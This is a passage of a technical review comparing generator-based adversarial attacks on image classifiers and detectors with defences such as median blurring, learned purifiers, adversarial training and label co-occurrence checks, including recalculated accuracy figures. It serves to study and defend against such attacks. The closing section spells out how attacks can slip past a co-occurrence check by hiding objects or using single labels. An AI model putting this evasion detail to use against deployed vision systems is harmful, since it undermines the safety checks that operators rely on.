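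The check is more likely to catch an attack that only partly succeeds. If the victim still reports the sofa and adds a bicycle, the pair may have an entry of 0 in the matrix. The matrix is also permissive, since one odd photograph in the training set is enough for a pair to always pass. GAMA needed no secret information to exploit this. It used the matrix to pick sensible sentences and did not optimise against a context check, so any advantage against one is a by-product. Aich and colleagues used a context score to measure how often GAMA's victims report pairs that pass.

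### How well the perturbations transfer

To compare the methods on equal terms, Aich and colleagues retrained GAP, CDA, TAP and BIA on multi-object images, adapting the losses of GAP and CDA to classifiers that output several labels. They then attacked six undefended ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 10. The table gives the classifiers' average top-1 accuracy under attack by generators trained against a VGG19 surrogate, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Two of the six classifiers, VGG16 and VGG19, have nearly the same design as the surrogate. The columns that exclude them show averages calculated from the published results for the other four.

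| Method | Trained on VOC, all six victims (%) | Trained on VOC, without VGG (%) | Trained on COCO, all six victims (%) | Trained on COCO, without VGG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.8 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 75.5 |
| GAP | 51.0 | 65.0 | 39.6 | 51.7 |
| CDA | 37.7 | 50.1 | 36.4 | 48.2 |
| TAP | 37.2 | 52.4 | 17.1 | 24.3 |
| BIA | 35.8 | 51.4 | 24.4 | 35.2 |
| GAMA | 19.6 | 27.8 | 19.8 | 28.6 |

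When trained on Pascal VOC, GAMA lowers average accuracy from 73.83 to 19.61 per cent, while BIA, the next best method, lowers it to 35.75 per cent. GAMA reduces the two VGG models to about 3 per cent accuracy, but the other four keep between 22 and 34 per cent. When the VGG models are excluded, TAP and BIA are no better than CDA, so their middle-layer objectives brought no advantage on unfamiliar designs with a training set this small.

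With the larger COCO dataset, TAP overtakes GAMA. Some of that gap may be chance, since five GAMA runs that differed only in their random seed gave scores between 45.5 and 50.9 per cent on one victim. But the same TAP generator also did better against detectors, reducing mean average precision from 0.594 to 0.113, while GAMA reduced it only to 0.187. On ImageNet, GAMA led in the other five combinations of surrogate and training set. Aich and colleagues suspect that TAP and BIA depend heavily on which middle layer the attacker picks, and that a good layer for one dataset may be a poor one for another. They also note that both methods bring accuracy close to zero if the attacker trains on ImageNet itself. GAMA's advantage is therefore clearest when the attacker's training images differ from the victim's.

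A GAMA generator trained on VOC was less effective against multi-label victim models when it used three surrogate models at once than when it used VGG19 alone. The victim models' average Hamming score was 43.6 per cent with three surrogates and 32.7 per cent with VGG19, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

Naseer and colleagues had already shown how much transfer depends on the surrogate. Their CDA generator trained against VGG-16 on ImageNet fooled VGG-19 99.4 per cent of the time but ResNet-152 only 52.6 per cent. In the opposite direction, a generator trained against ResNet-152 fooled both VGG models more than 93 per cent of the time. In the hardest case, the surrogate was a model for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, and the generator was trained on comics. That generator fooled VGG-19 on 48.5 per cent of photographs. Random noise of the same size, which involves no adversarial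 training, changed the label on 23.6 per cent, about half as many.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares seven generation-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with a budget of 16, larger than in the *GAMA* experiments. The undefended victim models were four convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The averages below are calculated from the published success rates for individual models.

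| Method | What distinguishes it | Convolutional networks (%) | Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | Relativistic loss on final outputs | 97.7 | 60.8 |
| TAP | Difference in middle-layer features | 99.2 | 78.9 |
| ADA | Distracts the surrogate's attention and varies the attacks | 79.4 | 32.2 |
| GE-ADVGAN | Edits the training signal using frequency-altered copies | 82.1 | 23.8 |
| DiffAttack | Changes the image inside a diffusion model | 60.5 | 41.7 |
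| FAP | Concentrates on frequencies that matter to many models | 66.3 | 26.9 |
| DSVA | Targets features of transformers trained without labels | 84.5 | 53.0 |

The two methods from 2019 and 2021 still perform best. DSVA beats TAP on only one of the eight victims, a standard vision transformer, with 56.3 against 53.5 per cent. The comparison may not be entirely even, because the generators of ADA, GE-ADVGAN and DSVA may have been trained on surrogates other than ResNet-50, the benchmark's default. An attack normally works best on its own surrogate, but these three did worse on ResNet-50 than on the other three convolutional networks. GAMA and LPD-Attack are missing from the comparison, so it gives no new ranking for scenes with several objects.

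Wang and colleagues call CDA "CDTP" and the generator attack TAP "LTP". They use "TAP" for an unrelated attack that optimises single images and explicitly rewards smooth perturbations. A reader who confuses the two attacks called TAP could wrongly conclude that the generator has a smoothness term.

The benchmark also shows that one argument for generators is out of date. Aich and colleagues wrote in 2022 that perturbations optimised for a single image transfer poorly. OPS, a newer attack of that kind, averages over many altered copies of the image and the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as its surrogate, it reached 94.8 per cent on the four transformers, well above any generator in the table. Generators are still faster than attacks of this kind.

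### The pattern in the pixels

All six objectives reward a change in a model's response. None contains a term for coarse shapes, repeated textures or low spatial frequencies (brightness changes that extend over many pixels), so whatever pattern produces the change is a by-product. Claims about the pattern therefore need separate evidence, and there is less of it than there is on transfer.

Naseer and colleagues report that CDA's output is fairly smooth in the first rounds of training and later develops what they call "locally strong patterns". They illustrate this with example images but give no figure for the share of low frequencies. They also measured success rates and found that, as training goes on, the attack becomes stronger against ordinary models and weaker against models hardened by adversarial training. The length of training may also affect how well a filter works, since the same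 method could produce a smoother or a finer pattern depending on when the attacker stops.

The design of perturbation generators suggests that they leave repeated textures. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it should produce much the same pattern across an even area such as a clear sky. If the network halves the image twice before enlarging it, the pattern on such an area could repeat every four pixels. Clipping adds to the effect by making the change exactly +10 or −10 wherever the generator's output differs from the original by more than the budget, as in the flat patch of 90s and 110s in the previous section. A checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks repeats every four pixels, and on a flat patch a 3 × 3 median blur leaves it unchanged because five of the nine pixels in each window match the centre pixel. A generator could therefore leave a pattern that survives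 the blur, but this arithmetic does not show that GAMA or any other generator does so.

CDA's reputation for smoothness comes from an optional step at the time of attack. Before clipping the trained generator's output, the attacker can run a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter (a weighted average that favours the central pixel) over it. During training, the generator's output is clipped and passed to the surrogate without any smoothing.

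Naseer and colleagues tested smoothing with a generator trained on paintings and a budget of 16. Against three adversarially trained models, smoothing raised the attack's success rate from 65–75 per cent to 76–85 per cent. Against three ordinary models other than the surrogate, it lowered the rate slightly, for instance from 98.9 to 93.6 per cent on ResNet-152. Larger filters weakened the attack on both kinds of model.

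Smoothing weakened CDA much more when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a budget of 10 on their four sets of small images. It raised the victim models' accuracy by an average of 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the surrogate. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 surrogate, accuracy rose from 66.4 to 86.7 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent on clean images. On pictures of house numbers, however, smoothing made almost no difference with three of the four surrogates.

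These results suggest that much of CDA's effect on ordinary models lies in fine detail, which a defender's filter might remove. However, both experiments tested only the attacker's smoothing, which happens before clipping. CDA's generator outputs a whole image, so the attacker's filter blurs the picture's own edges along with the perturbation, and clipping then limits the combined change. A defender applies a median blur after clipping, to the image the victim receives.

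In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a single-image attack called TIM smooths the gradient with a Gaussian filter at each step. It succeeded 32.3 per cent of the time against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, compared with 13.3 per cent for the same attack without smoothing. Smoother perturbations can therefore survive one kind of cleaning better, although smoothing made no difference or lowered the success rate against most of the undefended models. Extending this result to generators and median filters is an inference.

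A defender with access to a generator's perturbations could measure the frequency content directly. If $\hat\delta(k)$ is the strength of the perturbation at spatial frequency $k$, obtained with a Fourier transform, the share below a cutoff $k_0$ is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{|k| \le k_0} |\hat\delta(k)|^2}{\sum_{k} |\hat\delta(k)|^2}$$

For an averaging filter, this share is a good guide to how much of the perturbation will survive, because the filter weakens each frequency by a fixed factor whatever the image shows. The effect of a median blur on a given frequency depends on the image. The pixel-by-pixel checkerboard has the highest frequency an image can hold, yet a 3 × 3 median leaves it unchanged on a flat patch. On the sloping patch in the previous section, the same filter cuts each change from 10 to 2. A generator whose perturbations consist mainly of fine detail could therefore still get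 some of them past a median blur.

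## Measuring what the blur recovers against generator attacks

Aich and colleagues put a 3 × 3 median blur in front of three ImageNet classifiers and attacked them with GAP, CDA, TAP, BIA and GAMA. They report accuracy under these attacks with the blur in one table and without it in another, but do not calculate the difference, which is the blur's effect on accuracy.

### Accuracy with the filter and without it

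With median blurring, the three classifiers average 37.0 per cent accuracy under one version of GAMA. To decide whether to blur, an operator also needs their average accuracy under the same attack without the filter. If that were 29 per cent, blurring would raise accuracy by 8 points, but if it were 42 per cent, blurring would lower it by 5.

Write $A$ for accuracy under attack without the filter and $A_f$ for accuracy under the same attack with it. Let $C$ and $C_f$ be the corresponding accuracies on clean images. Then

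$$\text{recovery} = A_f - A, \qquad \text{clean cost} = C - C_f$$

The accuracies under attack with and without the blur have to come from the same method, surrogate model, training images, perturbation budget and victims. The 17-point difference between 37.0 per cent and the 19.6 per cent average given for GAMA in the previous section therefore doesn't measure recovery. The 19.6 comes from a generator trained against VGG19 and tested on six victims, while the 37.0 comes from one trained against DenseNet169 and tested on three.

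The drop in accuracy from $C_f$ to $A_f$ is also misleading on its own. Suppose an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 80 to 40 per cent without a filter, and from 50 to 35 per cent with a poor one. The filter reduces the drop from 40 points to 15, but the classifier makes more mistakes on both clean and attacked images.

Recovery and clean cost together determine when filtering every image is worthwhile. If a share $q$ of the incoming images carries the attack, the filter raises overall accuracy when

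$$q > \frac{\text{clean cost}}{\text{clean cost} + \text{recovery}}$$

This holds only for a positive recovery, and it weights all errors equally. An operator who considers one misread stop sign worse than a hundred misread shop signs would weight them differently.

### Generators trained on Pascal VOC

Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary material for “GAMA”*, report the blur test for generators trained on Pascal VOC against a DenseNet169 surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 10. The victim models are VGG16, ResNet152 and DenseNet121. The table compares their average accuracy with the blur to their average without it, which is calculated from the individual results in the main paper. Changes in this and the later tables are calculated from unrounded figures.

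| Attack | No blur (%) | 3 × 3 blur (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 70.1 | −3.8 |
| GAP | 57.1 | 58.4 | +1.3 |
| CDA | 51.0 | 47.5 | −3.6 |
| TAP | 41.9 | 38.8 | −3.1 |
| BIA | 39.4 | 38.6 | −0.8 |
| GAMA | 28.7 | 37.0 | +8.3 |

The blur recovers about 8 points of accuracy against GAMA and 1 against GAP, but lowers accuracy against the other three attacks. Under CDA, the drop is almost as large as on clean images, as one would expect if the blur removed image detail but left the perturbation's effect intact.

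Even against GAMA, the blur recovers less than half of the lost accuracy, leaving it 37 points below the level with no attack and no blur. Blurring also lowers accuracy on clean images by 3.8 points, so applying it to every image raises overall accuracy only if more than 31 per cent of them carry a GAMA perturbation. For GAP the threshold is 74 per cent, and for CDA, TAP and BIA the blur would not raise overall accuracy at any share of attacked images.

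With median blurring, GAMA remains the strongest attack on average, but its lead over the next best falls from 10.6 points to 1.5. On ResNet152 it is weaker than both TAP and BIA, lowering accuracy to 52.1 per cent, compared with 48.9 for TAP and 51.0 for BIA. The supplement's claim that GAMA "consistently shows better robustness" against defences is therefore too strong.

An operator who does not know which generator the attacker uses could also compare worst cases. The lowest average among the five attacks is 28.7 per cent without the blur and 37.0 per cent with it. The blur therefore improves the worst case, although it makes three of the five attacks more damaging. This may not hold if the attacker uses a different generator or adapts to the filter.

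### Which DenseNet was the victim?

The supplement's text identifies the third victim model as DenseNet169, but the column heading in its table reads DenseNet121. If the text is right, the surrogate and one of the victims share an architecture, and the correct no-blur figures for comparison are different. The next table gives the change for each victim under both readings.

| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet152 | Third victim, if DenseNet121 | Third victim, if DenseNet169 |
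|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.6 | −3.3 | −2.5 | −4.1 |
| GAP | +5.1 | +0.2 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| CDA | −3.1 | −3.1 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| TAP | −5.0 | −2.0 | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| BIA | −1.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +2.7 |
| GAMA | +4.7 | +10.3 | +10.1 | +14.5 |

Under the DenseNet169 reading, BIA's average change goes from −0.8 to +0.3 points, while the average changes for the other four attacks keep their signs. GAMA's recovery rises to 9.8 points.

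The third victim model is probably DenseNet121, as the column heading says. If so, its response to the blur is close to ResNet152's, differing by no more than 1.6 points under any attack. If it is DenseNet169, the response differs from ResNet152's by 3 to 5 points under every attack, in some cases upwards and in others downwards. Similar responses do not prove which model was used, and the change for BIA is too small to matter in either case.

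The supplement also lists the average clean accuracy with the blur as 69.92 per cent, but the three entries in that row average 70.10. The blur therefore lowers clean accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, not 4.0.

Aich and colleagues also give no error bars for the blur test. Their five GAMA runs with different random seeds and no blur had a standard deviation of about two points on a ResNet152 victim. Retraining would probably move the figures with and without a blur in the same direction, so their difference should vary less than either figure. Even so, the changes for GAP and BIA are too small to show whether the blur helps or harms against those methods.

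The blur's net benefit depends heavily on the victim model. With VGG16, it lowers the score on clean images the most, by 5.6 points, and recovers the least against GAMA, at 4.7 points. More than half of all images would have to carry GAMA perturbations before the blur gave VGG16 a net gain, compared with about a fifth for DenseNet121.

### Generators trained on MS COCO

The main paper includes the same test for generators trained on MS COCO, again with DenseNet169 as the surrogate. Aich and colleagues observe that GAMA still beats the earlier methods when the victim filters its input. Comparing these results with those obtained without a blur shows the filter's effect much more clearly than the VOC experiment does.

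| Attack | No blur (%) | 3 × 3 blur (%) | Change (points) | Attacked share above which blurring pays (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 40.9 | 45.5 | +4.6 | 45 |
| CDA | 48.1 | 51.0 | +2.9 | 57 |
| TAP | 32.7 | 38.0 | +5.3 | 42 |
| BIA | 35.4 | 42.0 | +6.5 | 37 |
| GAMA | 14.2 | 35.9 | +21.7 | 15 |

The blur now raises average accuracy against all five attacks, by nearly 22 points in the case of GAMA. On ResNet152, accuracy under GAMA rises from 21.6 to 49.7 per cent. All five averages also improve if the third victim is DenseNet169, so the uncertainty about that model's label does not affect this result.

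Without a blur, classifiers keep 28.7 per cent accuracy against the GAMA generator trained on VOC and 14.2 per cent against the one trained on COCO. With the blur, the figures are 37.0 and 35.9 per cent, so nearly all the advantage that GAMA gains from training on COCO disappears. For CDA and BIA, the COCO-trained generator is stronger than the VOC-trained one without the blur but weaker with it.

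One possible explanation is that training on the larger dataset leads the generator to put more of its effect into fine detail, which a small median window can remove. This is a guess, because Aich and colleagues do not measure the frequency content of the perturbations. Training on COCO also changes the number of categories the surrogate has to recognise, from 20 to 80, and the number of passes the generator makes over the data, from ten to five. The same objective, surrogate architecture and budget gave recoveries of 8 and 22 points, so the name of an attack method is not enough to predict how well a blur will work against it.

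Neither experiment tests blurring on adversarial images with several objects. The generators learned from scenes with several objects, but the victims in the blur test are single-label ImageNet classifiers, so the results do not show how blurring affects a multi-label classifier or a detector. Aich and colleagues also tried only one window size, and none of the generators was trained with a blur in front of its surrogate. He and colleagues broke the filter completely when they included it in the optimisation of individual images. A generator could be trained against the filter in the same way, and the recoveries above give little indication of how well blurring would work against such an attacker.

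### A learned purifier

The same comparison gives a worse result for the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP), a more elaborate defence. NRP is a neural network meant to remove perturbations before the classifier receives the image. It is trained to make the deep features of a perturbed image match those of the clean one. Aich and colleagues tested it on the same victims and with the same ten generators.

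| Attack | VOC-trained, with NRP (%) | Change (points) | COCO-trained, with NRP (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 45.8 | −11.3 | 38.0 | −2.9 |
| CDA | 43.8 | −7.2 | 44.5 | −3.6 |
| TAP | 37.7 | −4.2 | 25.4 | −7.2 |
| BIA | 34.8 | −4.6 | 27.0 | −8.4 |
| GAMA | 26.1 | −2.6 | 11.4 | −2.7 |

The purifier lowers average accuracy under every attack, whichever training set the attacker used. It also lowers accuracy on clean images by 11.5 points, from 73.9 to 62.4 per cent. In all ten cases the classifiers do better with the median blur than with the purifier, and the blur lowers clean accuracy by only a third as much.

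The fall from clean to attacked accuracy can be misleading on its own. Under the VOC-trained GAMA generator, that fall is 45 points without a defence and 36 with the purifier. The classifiers make more errors with the purifier, but the fall is smaller for all five VOC-trained generators because clean accuracy drops by more than accuracy under attack.

For the COCO-trained BIA generator, the main paper gives an average of 23.68 per cent, but the three entries average 27.01 per cent, the figure used in the table above. The printed value would make the purifier look more harmful than it was.

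NRP's changes to clean images reduce accuracy by amounts that vary greatly between classifiers: 13.9 points on VGG16, 15.0 on ResNet152 and 5.6 on the third. These ten comparisons give an operator of these three models no reason to use NRP against generator perturbations at a budget of 10, but they do not establish that it fails against every attack or with every classifier.

### An adversarially trained classifier

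Aich and colleagues also attacked a ResNet50 hardened by adversarial training with projected gradient descent, an iterative attack much like BIM. The scales on their bar charts run from 44.8 to 45.6 per cent for the COCO-trained generators and from 44.5 to 45.5 for the VOC-trained ones. The bars for clean images and for the attacks all fall within these ranges, so none of the five attacks changes accuracy by more than about one point.

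The hardened ResNet50 is stable, but its accuracy on clean images is about 30 points below the 74.6 per cent of an ordinary ResNet50. The table compares the two models under attack, taking the hardened model's accuracy as 45 per cent throughout.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet50, VOC-trained attack (%) | Gain from hardening (points) | Ordinary ResNet50, COCO-trained attack (%) | Gain from hardening (points) |
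|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 57.8 | −13 | 40.8 | +4 |
| CDA | 52.3 | −7 | 50.5 | −5 |
| TAP | 38.4 | +7 | 27.3 | +18 |
| BIA | 37.1 | +8 | 37.2 | +8 |
| GAMA | 28.0 | +17 | 11.0 | +34 |

Hardening quadruples accuracy against the COCO-trained GAMA generator, but in three of the ten cases the ordinary model under attack still outperforms the hardened one. Replacing the model improves overall accuracy only if GAMA perturbations affect more than about 64 per cent of images in the VOC case or 47 per cent in the COCO case. If an operator expects attacks to be rare, a median blur sacrifices much less accuracy on clean images, though it offers less protection against the strongest generator.

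The main paper gives the budget used in this model's training as 4, while the supplement gives it as 8. Both charts show nearly the same clean accuracy, so they probably describe the same model with one wrong caption. The discrepancy matters to anyone repeating the test, because training against larger changes usually lowers clean accuracy more.

### Generators against defences in 2026

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes newer generation-based attacks and five defences, but no median blur. Two of the defences are NRP and adversarial training. A third, the High-level representation Guided Denoiser (HGD), is another learned purifier, and is trained by comparing the target model's features for cleaned and original images. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and combines the answers. Despite its name, it does not blur the image. DiffPure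 adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model.

The table shows the percentage of perturbed images that each defended model misclassifies at a budget of 16. It includes BIM (called I-FGSM in the benchmark) and OPS for comparison, both of which optimise each image separately against a ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
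|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| CDA | 42.1 | 94.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 32.5 |
| TAP | 41.1 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| ADA | 38.4 | 1.4 | 27.9 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| GE-ADVGAN | 41.2 | 73.5 | 36.0 | 59.8 | 45.3 |
| DiffAttack | 45.7 | 39.0 | 39.7 | 59.2 | 34.3 |
| FAP | 41.8 | 25.4 | 28.6 | 66.9 | 21.4 |
| DSVA | 42.5 | 72.7 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 46.9 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

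Wang and colleagues call these percentages attack success rates, but their formula counts every wrong answer on a perturbed image, including images the defended model would have misclassified anyway. The benchmark's tables have no row for clean images. The BIM results are a rough substitute because the attack transfers poorly, with rates of only 7.5 to 15.7 per cent against the four undefended transformers. Against the adversarially trained model, its rate is 39.7 per cent. Most of that figure is probably the model's ordinary error rate, and the same probably applies to the generators' 38 to 46 per cent. On this reading, the generators add few errors, which agrees with the flat results Aich and colleagues obtained at the smaller budget.

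HGD, by contrast, gives hardly any protection against CDA and TAP. Both mislead the defended model nearly as often as they mislead undefended convolutional networks, and BIM's rate of only 5.9 per cent shows that a high ordinary error rate is not the reason. DiffPure holds up better against these two attacks. Among the generators, DSVA and GE-ADVGAN do best against it, although they were weaker than CDA and TAP on undefended convolutional networks. GAMA's large lead also almost disappeared when the blur was applied, so an attack's rank against undefended models is a poor guide to its rank against defended ones.

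The purifier results vary more than the others. DSVA misleads the NRP-protected model on 15.3 per cent of images, while CDA misleads it on 70.8 per cent. ADA's result of 1.4 per cent against HGD is also unusually low compared with its 76 per cent success against an undefended Inception-v3, although the benchmark's printed average for ADA includes it.

These figures don't measure recovery, because the benchmark treats each defence as another victim model and does not report the same classifier with the defence switched off. They show that TAP defeats HGD, but not whether NRP is better than no defence. The 2022 experiments did make that comparison, and it revealed the purifier's failure.

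Generator attacks are also no longer the hardest test for a defence. OPS scores higher than every generator in the table against all five defences. Against DiffPure it reaches 88.9 per cent, compared with 46.9 per cent for the best generator.

### Perturbations from a latent space

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that combines image-by-image optimisation with a pretrained generative model, the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The encoder compresses a photograph into a smaller set of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture. The attacker adjusts the code in 150 steps so that the decoded picture increases the surrogate's error. Each step averages over four randomly resized and cropped versions of the picture, and after every tenth step the attack smooths the accumulated change to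 the code.

The decoder tends to turn changes in the code into broad, smooth changes in the picture. On 100 images, Shaar and colleagues found that the perturbations had much more of their energy at low spatial frequencies than those of the other attacks they compared. They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-style images against the same five defences as the benchmark, which again did not include a median blur. The table gives success rates in per cent for three surrogates.

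| Surrogate | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.6 | 91.3 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.3 | 95.0 | 62.4 | 81.0 | 73.1 |
| VGG-16 | 74.4 | 99.4 | 82.0 | 93.7 | 88.1 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack averages 70.8 per cent over the five defences, compared with 47.9 per cent for the best of its seven competitors. Shaar and colleagues attribute the advantage to the attack's smooth perturbations, which they think are harder for a purifier to separate from the picture.

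There are reasons to doubt that smoothness accounts for all of it. The attack has a nominal budget of 16 but enforces it only through a penalty, and its perturbations evidently go further. If no value changes by more than 16, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely two images agree, cannot fall below

$$20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{16} \approx 24.0 \text{ dB}$$

Shaar and colleagues report an average of 22.3 dB with the ResNet-50 surrogate, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per value, so at least some of the images must exceed the budget. Part of the change is reconstruction error, since encoding and decoding a picture without any attack gives 26.0 dB. The competing attacks that clip their changes at 16 were more tightly constrained.

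The perturbations are also visible. In a study, eight participants judged 19 per cent of the attacked images to be originals, compared with 91.5 per cent of the clean ones.

Removing the smoothing step from the attack raises its average success on undefended models from 89.9 to 98.2 per cent, so smoothing weakens the attack on those models. Shaar and colleagues did not repeat this test with the defences in place, where smoother changes might have helped the attack.

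Their comparison omits OPS. In the benchmark, when both attacks use a ResNet-50 surrogate, OPS succeeds more often than the latent attack against all five defences, and it stays within a strict limit of 16. The two sets of experiments appear comparable for four of the defences, since their results for DiffAttack and P2FA, which both sets test, differ by little more than one point. The results for NRP differ by 12 and 27 points, perhaps because Shaar and colleagues average over several classifiers behind the purifier. As in the 2022 experiments, NRP's performance seems to depend heavily on the model it protects.

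The latent attack's perturbations are smooth, and a median blur removes much less of a coarse pattern than of a fine one, so the blur may not help much against this attack. It might still alter the finer parts of a perturbation enough to restore some correct answers. To find out, an operator would need to measure the same four accuracies as before, on clean and attacked images with the filter on and off.

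## Building a co-occurrence check

A co-occurrence check tests whether the labels a victim model assigns to an image have appeared together before, so it cannot work with the single-label classifiers used in the blur tests. It uses no pixel values, and an operator can build it from the labels of the training images without training a model.

### From label pairs to a rule

Cai, Rane and colleagues set out the full rule in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022). They count pairs of objects, but the version here counts images so that one crowded photograph cannot dominate the table. For example, a photograph of ten people and three boats contains 30 person-boat pairs but counts as only one image.

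1. For every pair of labels $i$ and $j$, count the training images that contain both. Call this number $N_{ij}$.
2. Choose a threshold $\eta$. At zero, a single training image is enough to permit a pair.
3. List the different labels that the victim model reports for a new image.
4. Accept the list if every pair on it has a count above $\eta$. Otherwise, flag the image.

The decision depends only on the rarest pair. For a list of labels $L$, the check computes

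$$s(L) = \min_{i,j \in L,\ i \neq j} N_{ij}$$

and flags the image when $s(L) \le \eta$. The yes-or-no matrix from which GAMA picks its sentences corresponds to a threshold of zero. Longer lists have more chances to fail, because two labels make one pair and five labels make ten. The table itself stays small, with 190 distinct pairs for Pascal VOC and 3,160 for MS COCO.

### One list from two photographs

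Cai and colleagues illustrate the rule with a street photograph of a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. An attacker makes the detector label the crosswalk as a boat. The counts below are invented for illustration and describe 1,000 training images and five labels.

| | Person | Crosswalk | Stop sign | Boat | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 300 | 110 | 120 | 320 |
| Crosswalk | 300 | – | 100 | 0 | 4 |
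| Stop sign | 110 | 100 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 120 | 0 | 0 | – | 300 |
| Water | 320 | 4 | 1 | 300 | – |

With a threshold of zero, the clean photograph passes, because its three pairs have counts of 300, 110 and 100. After the attack, the detector reports a person, a boat and a stop sign. No training image contains both a boat and a stop sign, so the check flags the picture.

Suppose a camera at a harbour photographs a stop sign at the top of a slipway, with a person and a boat beside it. The detector identifies all three correctly, but the check flags this picture too. The two pictures have identical lists of detected objects, so no threshold can separate them. If the operator adds the harbour photograph to the training images to stop the false alarm, the attacked street photograph will also pass the check.

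The victim model's label set also limits the check. Neither VOC nor COCO has a category for crosswalks or water, so a check that relies on a detector trained on either dataset could not use them as evidence.

### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold permits fewer pairs, so the check catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. The next table shows how the rule handles twelve attacks, each replacing one label with another that the photograph lacks. Six start from the street photograph with all three labels, and six from one with only a person and a crosswalk.

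| Threshold | Pairs permitted (of 10) | Attacks caught (of 12) | Clean training images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 110 | 4 | 10 | 15.5 |
| 120 | 3 | 11 | 27.5 |

In this example, raising the threshold from 0 to 4 doubles the number of attacks caught and adds almost no false alarms, because it removes only pairs that rarely occur. Catching three more attacks raises the false alarm rate by 27 percentage points. At a threshold of 100, the check flags even the unaltered street photograph. The twelfth attack turns the crosswalk into water beside a person. That is the most common pair in the table, so the check would have to reject every pair to catch it.

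The zero in the first row is misleading. At a threshold of zero, the check can never flag an image that was used to build the table, because the table already includes all of that image's pairs. The operator should therefore measure false alarms on clean images kept out of the count. Without such a set, the operator can make a rough estimate from the training images. If one of them were left out of the table, the check would flag it only if it contained a pair found in no other image. The share of training images with such a pair estimates the false alarm rate for new pictures from the same source. In the example there is one, the only image with both a stop sign and water, which gives 0.1 per cent.

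### Probabilities and rare labels

Instead of raw counts, an operator can use conditional probabilities, dividing each count in a row by the number of images that contain the row's label. In the example, all 300 boat images show water, so the probability of seeing water when a boat is present is 100 per cent, and the probability of seeing a person is 40 per cent. Cai and colleagues divide each row by its sum instead and treat the results as these probabilities. Their method gives 71 per cent for water, or 300 of the boat row's 420, because the shares in a row have to add up to 100 per cent even though a picture of a boat can show both a person and water.

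Probabilities also depend on which object is taken as given. A person appears in 73 per cent of the 151 stop-sign images, while a stop sign appears in 14 per cent of the 775 images with a person. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the pair would pass only in the first direction, so the operator has to decide whether one direction is enough. Cai and colleagues avoid this by applying their threshold to the counts, which are the same in both directions.

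Raw counts have a different weakness, which is that any pair involving a rare label has a low count. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, a study of how models recognise objects in unusual company, use a measure that corrects for this, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of images that contain label $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share that contain both labels. The value lies between −1 and 1. It is zero if the two labels appear together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

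In the example, the crosswalk and the stop sign appear together in 100 images and have an NPMI of 0.28. The person and the boat appear together in 120, but their NPMI is −0.31 because people are so common that chance alone would put them in more boat pictures. A threshold on counts would therefore forbid the crosswalk with the stop sign before the person with the boat, and a threshold on NPMI would do the reverse. Neither is obviously better for a defence, because NPMI treats rare labels more fairly but a strict NPMI threshold would flag a person in a boat, which is an ordinary sight.

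### Lists that always pass

Deleting a label from a list removes pairs and adds none. The count of the rarest pair can therefore stay the same or rise, but it cannot fall:

$$L' \subseteq L \;\Rightarrow\; s(L') \ge s(L)$$

An attack that only hides objects thus never makes the check reject a list it would have accepted, whatever the threshold. Hiding an object can even make the check accept a list it would otherwise reject. The check rejects a person, a boat and a stop sign together, but if the perturbation also makes the detector miss the stop sign, the check accepts the remaining pair.

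This happens without the attacker planning it. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the attack tries to turn a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person into boats. The detector reports two boats in place of the dog and the sofa and misses the cat and the person, so the list of detected objects passes the co-occurrence check. The detector missed objects in this way more often at smaller perturbation budgets.

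Co-occurrence counts poorly predict which objects should be in an image, so they offer little help in detecting a hidden one. Of the 300 example images with a person and a crosswalk, only 60 also show a stop sign, so a crosswalk without a stop sign looks normal. A person is easier to predict, since 300 of the 344 crosswalk images contain one. But a rule that required a person at every crosswalk would flag the other 44, or 13 per cent of the clean crosswalk images.

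The check compares only different labels, so an image with a single reported label always passes. Many VOC images show only one category, and in these an attacker can replace the label with any other without failing the check. An attack on a crowded scene also passes if it gives every object the same wrong label.

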